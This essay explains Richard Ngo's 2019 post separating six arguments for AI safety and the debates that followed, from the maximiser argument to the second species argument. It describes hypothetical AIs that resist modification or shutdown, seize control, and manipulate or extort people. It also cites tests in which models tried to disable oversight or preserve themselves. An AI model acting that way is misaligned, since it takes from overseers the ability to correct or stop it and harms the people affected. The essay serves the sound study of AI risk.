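# Richard Ngo's "Disentangling Arguments for the Importance of AI Safety" (2019)

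## The post and its six arguments

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by Richard Ngo, is a short online essay about the reasons people give for treating AI safety as a priority. AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Ngo published the essay in January 2019 on his blog and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). It separates six arguments. It ends with a doubt about a field whose reasons keep changing, a comparison with early worries about nuclear weapons, and a request that researchers state which problem their agendas address. Ngo has since withdrawn much of the six-way division and treats four of the arguments as facets of one.

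At the time of the post, Ngo was a research engineer on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to the Future of Life Institute's conference biographies (2019). He worked on reward modelling, which trains a model to predict what people prefer and uses its predictions as the reward for training another system. By the time of Filan's interview with him, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he had moved to OpenAI to work on governance and forecasting, and had designed a widely known course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. He now works independently, according to his MATS profile, *Richard Ngo*.

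The essay grew out of Beneficial AGI 2019, a conference the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in the first week of January 2019. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, describes a two-day technical workshop followed by two and a half days with a wider group that included economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organisers had surveyed the participants and built panels around the questions that split them most, such as whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, and who or what should be in control. Ngo had met several lines of thought about AI risk before he went, but had seen them as parts of a single idea. At the conference, he was struck by how much the attendees' reasons for considering AI safety important differed.

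Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and a superintelligent AGI does it far better. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Takeoff is the transition, fast or slow, from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI.

Ngo calls his arguments distinct because a person can believe any one of them without believing any of the others. Two arguments can therefore be distinct even if they share a premise. He writes that the categories are subjective and overlap significantly, and that he does not necessarily endorse the arguments he lists. He also says that most of the arguments originate from the first or build on it. He orders them roughly from the most specific and actionable to the most general.

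### 1. Maximisers are dangerous

Ngo presents this as the thesis with which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom founded the field. It has four premises:

1. A superintelligent AGI will behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, because any other behaviour is demonstrably irrational.
2. Nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values precisely.
3. An AI that optimises very hard for any other function will rapidly seize control, and will build a future that contains very little of what people value.
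4. Once past human level, an AI will become more intelligent so quickly that nobody can notice and correct the error, and it will then prevent people from modifying it or shutting it down.

It follows that whoever builds a superintelligent AGI with anything short of the right utility function loses the future, and gets no second try.

A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome. A maximiser picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given *a*. The reason to expect this of a superintelligence comes from coherence theorems. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money. More generally, an agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to follow a strategy when a plainly better one is available,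 and a very capable agent presumably would not do that.

On the second premise, Muehlhauser drew on moral philosophy, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. The third premise combines two ideas. The first is Goodhart's law, that a measure which tracks what we want in ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. The second is that control is a "convergent instrumental subgoal", meaning it is useful for almost any final goal, because an agent can achieve more with plenty of resources and no off switch. As for speed, Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarised Bostrom's story, in which a machine of human intelligence designs a smarter machine, which designs a smarter one still, with no special reason for the result to share our goals. Ngo adds that more hardware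 might also produce a rapid increase in intelligence.

Ngo names four critics of this argument. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reject the fourth premise and do not expect the intelligence of AI to increase very quickly and discontinuously. Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah dispute the relevance of expected utility maximisation.

Drexler had made his case at the workshop. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) started from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development and perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks, he argued, so people can automate it and steadily improve AI without any single agent that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the full report, Drexler (2019) treated agents as one class of product among others and denied that a system composed of rational agents must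 maximise a utility function. He also warned that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces his objection to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The first premise is easy to prove. If a machine only hums, we can assign the value 1 to every history in which it hums and 0 to every other, and its humming then maximises expected utility. The reply accepts the logic and objects only that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

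The objection seems right. A coherence theorem by itself gives no reason to fear the humming machine, and the maximiser argument needs a further premise, that the AI's utility function concerns outcomes in the wider world. That premise may well be justified, for instance because people train AIs to bring about outcomes. Shah (2019) still wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #43* that, of Ngo's arguments, he was probably most worried about the target loading problem and the maximiser argument recast in terms of goal-directedness.

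### 2. The target loading problem

Ngo's premise here is that even if someone did write down exactly what a superintelligent agent should do, nobody knows how, even in theory, to make an agent that actually tries to do it. The conclusion is that if people build a superintelligent AGI before solving this problem, its goals will differ from the ones they meant to give it. By its goals he means the ones an observer would ascribe to it when taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and aims. The claim therefore does not depend on finding a goal written down inside the machine.

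Ngo's motivating example is evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced creatures with goals very different from just spreading their genes. Machine learning has a similar problem. Developers can specify rewards for only a finite number of cases. Infinitely many rules fit those cases but differ elsewhere, and a neural network may extrapolate in a way no human would. It is unclear how much the comparison with evolution proves, since developers can inspect and retrain their systems, which natural selection could not do. But it does show that strong selection for one thing can produce a capable agent that cares about other things.

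Ngo credits Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with explaining how this problem differs from the "inner optimiser problem". In the inner optimiser problem, training produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. Ngo wanted something more general that did not depend on what counts as an optimiser. He later mostly called this more general problem inner misalignment.

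The argument shows only that an agent would have the wrong goals, which is not yet a disaster. Reaching that conclusion requires a premise from the maximiser argument, that an AI with the wrong goals takes control. The speed of takeoff matters less. A slow takeoff would leave more time to find the mistake, but would not by itself provide a way to fix it.

### 3. The prosaic alignment problem

Prosaic AGI is AGI that developers build by extending known methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. Ngo takes the argument from Christiano, and its first premise is that developers could plausibly build AGI this way. Shortly after such AIs reach human level, or even before, they become the dominant economic actors. They control the most important corporations, earn most of the money and have enough political influence that people cannot coordinate to limit their use. Companies and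 nations that slow down to align their AI more closely with their values lose out to those that do not. As the AIs pass human level, their decisions become too complex for people to understand or give feedback on without new techniques, and eventually nobody can correct the differences between the AIs' values and ours. The conclusion is that AIs that do not prioritise human values will control most of the resources of the far future.

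Christiano gave the example of an autonomous organisation that a learning system runs for profit. The shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and the law can restrain it. A much more capable one might profit by influencing government policy, extorting people or manipulating them, and Christiano saw no ready way to train it on what the shareholders really want rather than on a signal that is easy to calculate. He has also described an overseer who must judge an AI's design for a particle accelerator when the AI supports it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything beyond human understanding.

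None of this has to happen suddenly. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) observed that Christiano drops the discontinuity in Bostrom's account but keeps the focus on alignment. Christiano's argument relies on competition instead, because without it everyone could wait until oversight caught up. Ngo also states the argument rather more confidently than Christiano did, writing that laggards will lose and that people will be unable to set limits. Christiano thought people could probably handle the situation, with a significant risk that they would not.

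Ngo adds that aligning many agents with many humans is much harder than aligning one agent with one human, since two agents that faithfully serve different people may conflict when those people want different things. He speculates that the presence of other agents could make even a single agent harder to align. For example, an AI might try to respect its user by asking what the user would want if it did not manipulate them. But if another AI would have manipulated the user anyway, the answer would not reveal the user's own values.

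### 4. The human safety problem

Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the field's early days, had drawn attention to the case in which an AI does what a person wants and the person is the problem. Ngo's premise is that no human is "safe", by which he means someone whose absolute power would lead to a good long-term future for humanity. It follows that an AI that extrapolates and implements the values of even a very altruistic human is not good enough.

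The familiar version of the premise is that power corrupts and that much of morality is mixed up with social signalling. Ngo thinks a subtler version is stronger. Treating people as mostly rational agents who pursue their goals and values makes sense in everyday life but breaks down in extreme cases, such as addictive superstimuli or unusual moral predicaments, which implies that human values are somewhat incoherent. Running his own brain for a billion years would be another extreme case, and he thinks it very likely that his values would shift or distort radically, in a way his original self would not endorse. Yet a good future requires a human, or a succession of humans, to keep "broadly acceptable" values over astronomically long periods. He chose that phrase over "our own values" because he does not know how much change we should accept, though he would rule out a very narrow circle of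 moral concern or a desire to see one's enemies suffer as much as possible.

One reply is to entrust the future to a group with good procedures. Ngo grants that a committee would presumably have lower variance than one person. But as the committee grows, it faces the well-known problems of democracy, and he doubts that democracy is robust over millennia. He mentions Alex Zhu's suggestion that an individual and a civilisation face roughly the same problem in keeping their values coherent, since each is made up of parts that often want different things. One LessWrong reader proposed storing a canonical copy of the brain, letting it run for 30 days, then handing control to a fresh copy. This would prevent drift, but it would also prevent moral learning, and a copy could still meet a strange situation in its first week and choose badly. The reader agreed that such situations probably exist.

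Ngo softens the argument in two ways. AGI might help to reduce the drift, and people might be able to postpone the whole problem until civilisation is stable. The second is a significant concession in a list of reasons to prioritise AI safety now.

Dai's posts on related themes from the second half of 2018 had won him $2,500 in a prize round that Mowshowitz and Slepnev ran. He told Ngo that the list still lacked an argument he had made for years, that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many philosophical questions that humans find hard. This differs from the human safety problem, since a person could keep perfectly stable values for a billion years and be wrong about ethics throughout. The two are evidently easy to confuse, because Shah summarised the human safety problem in the terms of Dai's argument.

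### 5. Misuse and vulnerabilities

Here Ngo assumes that AGI always carries out our intentions as well as it can, and he describes four ways the result might still be catastrophic.

An AI better than any human at science and engineering could invent very destructive weapons much faster than people can. People may be irrational or malicious enough to use them even if that means extinction, especially if the weapons come before better ways to coordinate globally. Someone may also invent a technology that destroys us through bad luck or carelessness. Bostrom has discussed the general form of this danger as the "vulnerable world hypothesis".

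AI could also disrupt political structures, for example through psychological manipulation far more effective than any before. The extreme case is a very stable totalitarian state, in which automated surveillance and enforcement give the leaders a monopoly on power that nobody can break.

People might also put AI in charge of large projects, such as climate engineering or colonising the galaxy, without enough oversight or checking, and a software or hardware bug could then lead to a catastrophic mistake. Finally, people could use AIs to hack critical infrastructure, including the AIs that manage those projects. Besides exploiting the usual security holes, hackers could use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system, or poison the data it learns from.

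The conclusion is that solving alignment would not be enough for safety. The hacking requires bad intentions, and they largely explain the tyranny, but the bug in the climate project and the unlucky invention could both happen without them.

### 6. The argument from large impacts

The last argument assumes the least. Even if we are very uncertain how people will develop and deploy AGI, it seems likely to have a very large impact on the world, so research into how to direct that impact could be very valuable. Ngo gives a weak version (6.1) and a strong one (6.2).

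In the weak version, AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, and will therefore affect the trajectory of the long-term future. Ngo cites a 2018 talk in which Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noted that the conclusion also requires feasible ways to improve those long-term effects. There may not have been any during the industrial revolution. Someone in 1780 might have foreseen that steam would change everything and still have had no idea what to do about it. Ngo guesses that AI will be easier to influence, because it will develop faster and so concentrate power during the transition. However, concentrated power is easier to steer only for people who have some access to it.

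The strong version starts from the premise that AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Our intelligence gave us the control we have over the world, so we should expect entities much more intelligent than us to end up controlling our future unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it. Ngo writes that we have not yet found any. The inference rests on a single precedent. It also leaves out what the new entities would want, and people might do well under machines that cared about their welfare. Ngo later developed this into what he called the second species argument, which explicitly includes the conflict between the AIs' goals and ours.

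### What each argument depends on

With the premises laid out, it is possible to check each argument for three common assumptions about AI risk.

| Argument | Misaligned AI? | Fast takeoff? | Bad human intentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximisers are dangerous | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Target loading problem | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Prosaic alignment problem | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Human safety problem | No | No | No |
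| 5. Misuse and vulnerabilities | No | No | On some routes |
| 6.1 Large impacts, weak | No | No | No |
| 6.2 Large impacts, strong | Implicitly | No | No |

Only the maximiser argument relies on a fast takeoff, so the other five would be unaffected even if Hanson and Christiano were entirely right about speed. Drexler's challenge applies to more of them. David Rooke, a reader on the EA Forum, objected that all six arguments treat AGI as an independent agent, when it might be a comprehensive set of services. Ngo replied that he was sceptical of Drexler's framework, but that if it proved accurate, the first two arguments would be much weaker, the third somewhat weaker, and the other three roughly unchanged. He was unsure whether 6.2 conflicted with the framework at all, since a conflict would require the very strong claim that AI will never be agentlike. He pointed out that some humans spend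 decades pursuing distant goals, learning whatever skills they need and manipulating other people along the way, and that an AGI anywhere near as agentlike as that would be cause for significant concern.

Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team promoted the post to the site's curated posts, though he wanted more links to earlier writing, including other taxonomies of AI risk. On the EA Forum, Aaron Gertler praised Ngo for summarising many points of view without trying to persuade anyone.

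## Are the arguments distinct, or one argument?

The best case for counting six separate arguments is that they depend on different facts and call for different remedies. A slow takeoff, for example, would undermine only the maximiser argument. A laboratory that could give an AI exactly the goals it intended would have solved the target loading problem, but would not have stopped a government from using such an AI to entrench itself.

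Treating misalignment and misuse as a single problem would obscure the possibility that solving one makes the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a person can use an AGI to set up a dictatorship only if the AGI does what that person wants. Better alignment can therefore make deliberate misuse easier. Some alignment methods might avoid this, but they argue that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Suppose that AGI is aligned with probability *p*, that aligned AGI leads to catastrophic misuse with probability *m*, and that misaligned AGI leads to a catastrophic takeover with probability *t*. The total risk is *pm* + (1 − *p*)*t*, so raising *p* reduces the risk only if *m* is smaller than *t*.

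### Two weak boundaries

Readers questioned two of the distinctions the post draws between arguments. Dai thought that the human safety problem (4) and misuse (5) were aspects of the same problem, namely that humans are not safe agents. Ngo's misuse category included humans carelessly destroying themselves with a technology. Dai replied that if an AI caused the same accident while pursuing a good goal, researchers would call it a failure of AI safety, so when humans cause it, it should count as a failure of human safety.

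Another reader, ESRogs, suggested that misuse concerns people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is that perhaps everyone would be, given enough power and a strange enough situation. Ngo agreed and gave the example of a world government run by a few particularly benevolent and wise people, with an AGI that carries out their practical commands as intended but cannot help them work out ethics. Misuse would no longer be a concern, but the human safety problem would remain, because we know of no form of government that is very likely to work well in the long term.

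Dai accepted the substance of the distinction between misuse and human safety problems, though he would still have called both human safety problems. Solving one can also make the other worse. Ngo thought a world government with mass surveillance could probably solve misuse, but it would also give a few people the kind of power that makes the human safety problem serious.

The distinction between the target loading problem (2) and the prosaic alignment problem (3) was less clear. A reader, JanB, argued that the prosaic alignment problem would not arise if people could build an agent that tries to do what they want, and asked whether it was just a concrete scenario for how the target loading problem could lead to catastrophe. Ngo answered that it could also result from outer misalignment, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour. But he conceded that the two were different types of thing,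 since the first is a gap in technical knowledge and the second is mostly a story about how people lose control of an economy run by AIs. Listing causes alongside scenarios can count the same danger twice. For this and other reasons, Ngo no longer thought that the post disentangled the arguments satisfactorily, and he promised to say so at the top.

### The second species argument

In a note now at the top of the post, Ngo writes that his views have shifted significantly. He now considers the maximiser argument (1), the target loading problem (2), the prosaic alignment problem (3) and the strong argument from large impacts (6.2) to be facets of one core argument, which he calls the second species argument. He no longer really thinks of the human safety problem (4) as an AI safety problem. The note does not mention misuse (5) or the weak argument from large impacts (6.1), so it leaves both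 unchanged.

The merger makes sense because the four arguments complement each other. The target loading problem adds the conflicting goals that the strong argument from large impacts leaves out. The maximiser and prosaic arguments add two routes to control, one sudden and one through economic competition.

Ngo developed the combined argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report that he began as a summary of other people's arguments and that increasingly came to represent his own views. He defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

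1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those AGIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. Many training environments reinforce goal-directedness, and the resulting goals will sometimes generalise to a larger scale.
3. By default, their goals will be misaligned with what we want, because human desires are complex and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
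4. These AGIs will gain control of humanity's future through their superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo was most confident in premise 1, then 4, then 3, then 2, assuming for each that the earlier premises are true. The probability of the whole argument is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3), where the bar means "given", so it cannot be higher than P(2 | 1), the factor he was least confident in. He worried that his reasoning about the goals of AGIs relied too much on anthropomorphism, but found it very unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems, since humans owe their success to both their intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive.

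The argument no longer has a fast takeoff as a premise. Ngo treats the speed of AI development as one of several factors that affect premise 4, along with how transparent AI systems are, how tightly people constrain them, and how well people cooperate. So if Hanson and Christiano are right about speed, the argument is less likely to succeed, but it could still succeed.

Shorter versions of the argument are weaker. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), an entry in a list of arguments for existential risk, goes directly from superior cognitive ability to human loss of control and the loss of most of the future's value. The entry includes the objections that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them, and that humans may dominate other species because they store and share knowledge through culture, rather than because individual humans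 are clever. Ngo's version allows a reply to both. Elephants have no large-scale goals that moths obstruct, and AIs could copy themselves and learn from each other, which would give them something like a culture.

However, the merger leaves the prosaic alignment problem hard to classify. Ngo says that the second species argument does not cover misuse or harmful structural changes, such as a shift in the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. He counts Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario as a structural change. In that scenario, society increasingly pursues what is easy to measure, and people gradually lose their influence over the future. This closely resembles the prosaic alignment problem, which Ngo's note includes in the second species argument. The prosaic problem probably belongs partly in each category, depending on whether the AIs seek power or people lose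 influence without the AIs seeking it.

### Goals without utility functions

Ngo's 2020 argument drops the maximiser argument's first premise, about utility functions, and requires only that agents have large-scale goals. He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree that depends on traits such as planning, judging actions by their consequences, and sensitivity to consequences distant in space and time.

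In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo published the discussion that this change provoked among readers of his draft. He had made Shah's point that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He expected Steve Omohundro's argument for convergent instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources, to work. Ngo replied that it works if an AGI has a certain type of long-term, large-scale goal, but that talking about utility functions does not help describe such a goal or show that an AGI will have one.

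Garfinkel then separated two readings of Omohundro's argument. On one reading, anything that maximises a utility function must try to accumulate resources without limit. This is false, because some utility functions favour other behaviour. On the other reading, a very large share of possible utility functions would lead an optimal agent to accumulate resources. That may be true, but it does not constrain what people build. Garfinkel compared it to the fact that a very large share of possible car designs lack a working steering wheel, from which we can infer little about real cars. Shlegeris wrote that he had changed his mind and that the others were right.

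Garfinkel's comparison can support either side, since engineers choose steering wheels because they make cars work. Matthew Graves, another commenter, made a similar point that aerodynamics limits which planes stay in the air, though not which ones people can build. Perhaps a drive for resources likewise makes an AI function better. Ngo thought this depended on training. If developers trained an AGI in a virtual world where it competed with other agents, there would almost definitely be pressure towards agency. If they trained it to process information, starting with language and then mathematics, the pressure might be very weak.

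Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, remained partly unconvinced. He compared two simple programs that use a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. A bitcoin miner keeps changing its input until the hash falls below a threshold. The other program hashes its input ten times and stops. Tallinn thought the miner very obviously has a meaningful utility function. One can invent a utility function for the other program, such as a preference for stopping after ten rounds, but it would be silly.

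Shah agreed that the programs differ, but asked why we should expect AGIs to resemble the miner. The usually cited coherence theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does not show which kind of program an AGI will be, although Shah expected something like the miner for other reasons. Tallinn accepted this but still thought that utility functions constrain the agents that really have them. He was highly uncertain which type AGI would be. Of the leading systems of the time, he classed the game-playing program AlphaZero with the miner and the language model GPT with the simple hasher. Ngo wanted to abandon the term "utility function" because people use it both for an explicit function inside an agent and for one that an observer fits to the agent's behaviour afterwards.

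Ngo seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Tallinn's example shows that real optimisers exist, but whether AGIs will be among them depends on how people train them, which premise 2 addresses. Giving up the theorem makes the argument less general, though. If the theorem had worked, it would have applied to any superintelligence, however people built it, whereas premise 2 depends on facts about training that nobody knew in 2020.

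More recent work makes premise 2 look more plausible, and Tallinn's decision to class language models with the simple hasher look less justified. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI whose behaviour results from many competing rules of thumb, instead of a single goal, would probably still be able to plan and would therefore recognise that power is useful. They also cite tests in which AI models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves, though it is uncertain how accurately the models' written reasoning reflects their internal computations.

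### Dai's many sources of risk

Even if the second species argument is correct, it may describe only part of the problem. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) restated his argument from the comments on Ngo's post that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. Dai at first saw three ways to get them. People could solve all the important problems in advance and program the solutions into an AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or the AI could learn philosophy from humans or simulations of humans.

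Other people's suggestions had since made Dai slightly more optimistic. Humanity might halt technological progress after building AI and spend thousands or millions of years reflecting. Alternatively, AIs might accept correction from their users, and the users who care about philosophy might keep a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. But he thought something was likely to go wrong on each path, given competition, poor coordination and the human safety problem.

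One reader, William_S, objected that a pretty good future might require much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai admitted there was a significant chance we would get lucky in this way, but did not want to rely on it. Shah thought that several of the difficulties Dai raised were independent of AI, and that an AI that accepts correction could help people solve them. Dai replied that understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem, so AI might help little with it while greatly accelerating technology. Shah thought the important question was whether AI would make the gap between technological and philosophical progress grow faster than it otherwise would. He suspected that AI might even narrow the gap, though he called his intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

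Their disagreement matters for deciding what counts as an AI safety problem. Ngo does not explain in his note why he stopped counting the human safety problem as one, but Shah's reasoning would support him, since human values could drift over a billion years with or without AI. But the problem is no less serious if it belongs to another field, and it becomes more urgent if AI leads people to settle the long-term future sooner.

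In 2019 Dai also listed 26 sources of AI risk. He hoped that avoiding all of them would mostly eliminate existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. The list includes wrongly learned goals and philosophical errors, but also extortion between AIs and the creation of suffering minds inside simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo later became a co-author, and by August 2021 the list had 35 entries. They now include persuasion tools that badly damage society's ability to reason, and narrow AI that makes weapons of mass destruction much cheaper.

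Dai wanted to emphasise that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures could be enough for disaster. But he admitted that his list was not fully disjunctive, because some items are subcategories or causes of others. For instance, the list includes both poor global coordination and too little time for safety research, and the first could cause the second. He suggested that someone might eventually turn the list into a graph, which would suit the material better because the 35 entries are not all independent routes to disaster.

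The number of arguments depends on how finely one divides the subject. One reader of Ngo's post had once counted close to 100 risks from AI, but thought they all reduced to a single argument, that a new technology could create many different global catastrophes. Most of the overviews surveyed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) use two, three or four categories.

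### How shared premises change the risk

The number of arguments matters less than how they depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that four arguments each have a 10% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Now suppose that all four need the same premise, which has a 20% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each argument independently has a 50% chance of holding. Each argument still has a 10% chance of holding overall, but the chance that at least one holds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 19%.

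The difference comes from how much each further argument adds. The table gives the chance that each argument holds and all those above it fail.

| Argument | Independent | Shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| D | 7.3% | 1.25% |
| At least one holds | 34.4% | 18.75% |

Shared premises also make refutations more important, because one argument's failure is evidence that the shared premise is false. Suppose we learn that argument A fails, but not why. The chance that at least one of the others holds is still 27% if the arguments are independent, but only about 10% if they share the premise.

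Both of these situations fit Ngo's original definition of "distinct", since in either one a person can believe any one of the four arguments without believing the others. The four arguments he later merged are clearly closer to the second situation, because they all need AIs capable enough to take control of the future. Misuse and the weak argument from large impacts are less closely related to those four, but they also require AI to become very powerful, so they are not fully independent either.

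Dung recommends estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI with a sum like the one in the table. Any single argument gives only a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen in another way. One can therefore add the probabilities of several "destruction stories", adjusting for their overlap. The estimate will still be too low if some stories are missing, which is a good reason to keep a long list like Dai's.

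Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the opposite direction. They reduce the case for risk to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways in which we might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
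- The AIs' goals keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Catastrophe requires all four ways of surviving to fail. To find its probability, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne multiply the chance that each one fails, given that those before it have failed. Dung notes that this gives an upper bound, since they may have overlooked other ways to survive. In their reply, they accept this in principle but doubt that they overestimate the risk by much. They also say they consider their categories useful for explaining the risk and deciding what to do, but not uniquely correct.

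Dung's sum assumes that each story is enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that it need not be. On the usual "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure devices have already weakened institutions when a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

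If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who assesses each harm separately could correctly conclude that none is an existential risk and still miss the danger. Her hypothesis also links AI's present social harms to extinction risk, two subjects that people usually treat separately. The weakest part of her case is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that became global. But the pandemic shows only that a crisis can spread quickly, and the world recovered from it.

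## Do changing reasons weaken the conclusion?

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, used the term "justification drift" for a community keeping its conclusion while its reasons change. He warned effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that if this happened with their interest in AI, they might be engaged in motivated reasoning, which means looking for arguments for a belief one already wants to hold. He compared the drift to a car's check engine light, which is a reason to check the engine even though it may be fine.

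Garfinkel had some grounds for suspicion. AI is unusually fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Outsiders were unlikely to correct mistakes, because sceptical AI researchers rarely wrote detailed objections and other sceptics feared sounding ignorant. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made most of the published case for catastrophic accidents, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the now-dominant approach of training large neural networks. Garfinkel still thought AI safety was more promising than most other causes.

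Ngo repeats the warning at the end of his post. He writes that more arguments generally make a conclusion more likely. But weak arguments are easy to invent, and a single strong one outweighs them all, so he takes the proliferation of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. This combines two observations, that people now hold many reasons and that the reasons have changed over time. Only the change is justification drift, since a field could have had six arguments from its first day.

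### The nuclear comparison

Ngo credits Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, with a comparison that makes the variety look less suspicious. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have feared them for at least four reasons:

- People might use them deliberately.
- Someone might set them off by accident.
- They might cause a chain reaction much larger than anticipated.
- They might destabilise politics, within countries or between them.

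Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s or early 1940s might therefore have disagreed about their reasons as much as AI safety advocates do, but their overall concern would still have been valid. At least one person, the physicist Leó Szilárd, did worry that early. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's case study of Szilárd, whom people cite as having predicted nuclear weapons years in advance and acted to reduce the risk.

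The comparison with nuclear weapons also applies when the reasons change. A LessWrong reader noted that the worst fear was once a chain reaction that would consume the whole Earth, and that nobody at the time could have predicted nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun. People have since dropped the chain reaction as a reason for concern and added nuclear winter, but this change doesn't make nuclear weapons any less dangerous.

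However, Barnes's comparison starts from a technology we already know is dangerous. One could presumably also list four reasons to fear a technology that turned out to be harmless. So the comparison shows that a valid concern can rest on many different reasons, but not that having many reasons makes a concern more likely to be valid. Ord (2022) recommends similar caution about the history of the atomic bomb, which he treats as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map.

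### Dai's reply and Ngo's four shifts

Dai thought the warning was unfair to the people who had been involved from the start. In his view, many of the other arguments had appeared in early discussions, but people had written them up less clearly or emphasised them less than the maximiser argument. He gave three examples:

- Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, clearly took the human safety problem into account.
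- Even earlier, Yudkowsky had described a "SysOp" scenario, in which an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with safer rules. This would partly remove the kind of vulnerability that Ngo lists under misuse.
- Early writers wanted a "singleton", a single agent in control of the world, partly because they expected an intelligence explosion. But some of them, including Dai, also feared that competition between many AIs would lead to an unavoidably bad outcome, which is close to the prosaic alignment problem.

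These examples cover the third, fourth and fifth of Ngo's arguments. They do not cover the target loading problem.

Ngo apologised and reworded the passage so that it referred to a field's conclusions instead of "your conclusions". He then listed four changes that he thought had taken place over the previous decade, while stressing that he was a newcomer and might be wrong:

1. People worried much more about the target loading problem.
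2. They focused less on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design ever better AIs. They focused more on the effects of additional hardware, and more of them expected a slow takeoff.
3. They considered the prosaic alignment problem more important and more tractable.
4. They had strongly criticised the use of coherence theorems to show that AGI would be an insatiable maximiser.

Ngo suggested three explanations for the shifts in the arguments. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, then rejected them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or the proponents might have overemphasised some of their beliefs or been misinterpreted, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo doubted that any one of these explained all four shifts. He thought none of them reflected badly on anyone, but that either of the first two would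 be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

### How much the shifts count as evidence

Dai objected that even an important field would attract some newcomers who disagreed, and some of its founders would change their minds. The shifts would therefore be evidence against the importance of AI safety only if there were more than one would expect in an important field, and he did not think there were. Ngo replied that the expected number was not a threshold. He had found more shifts than he had previously thought existed, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good" and so slightly lowered his confidence that AI safety was important.

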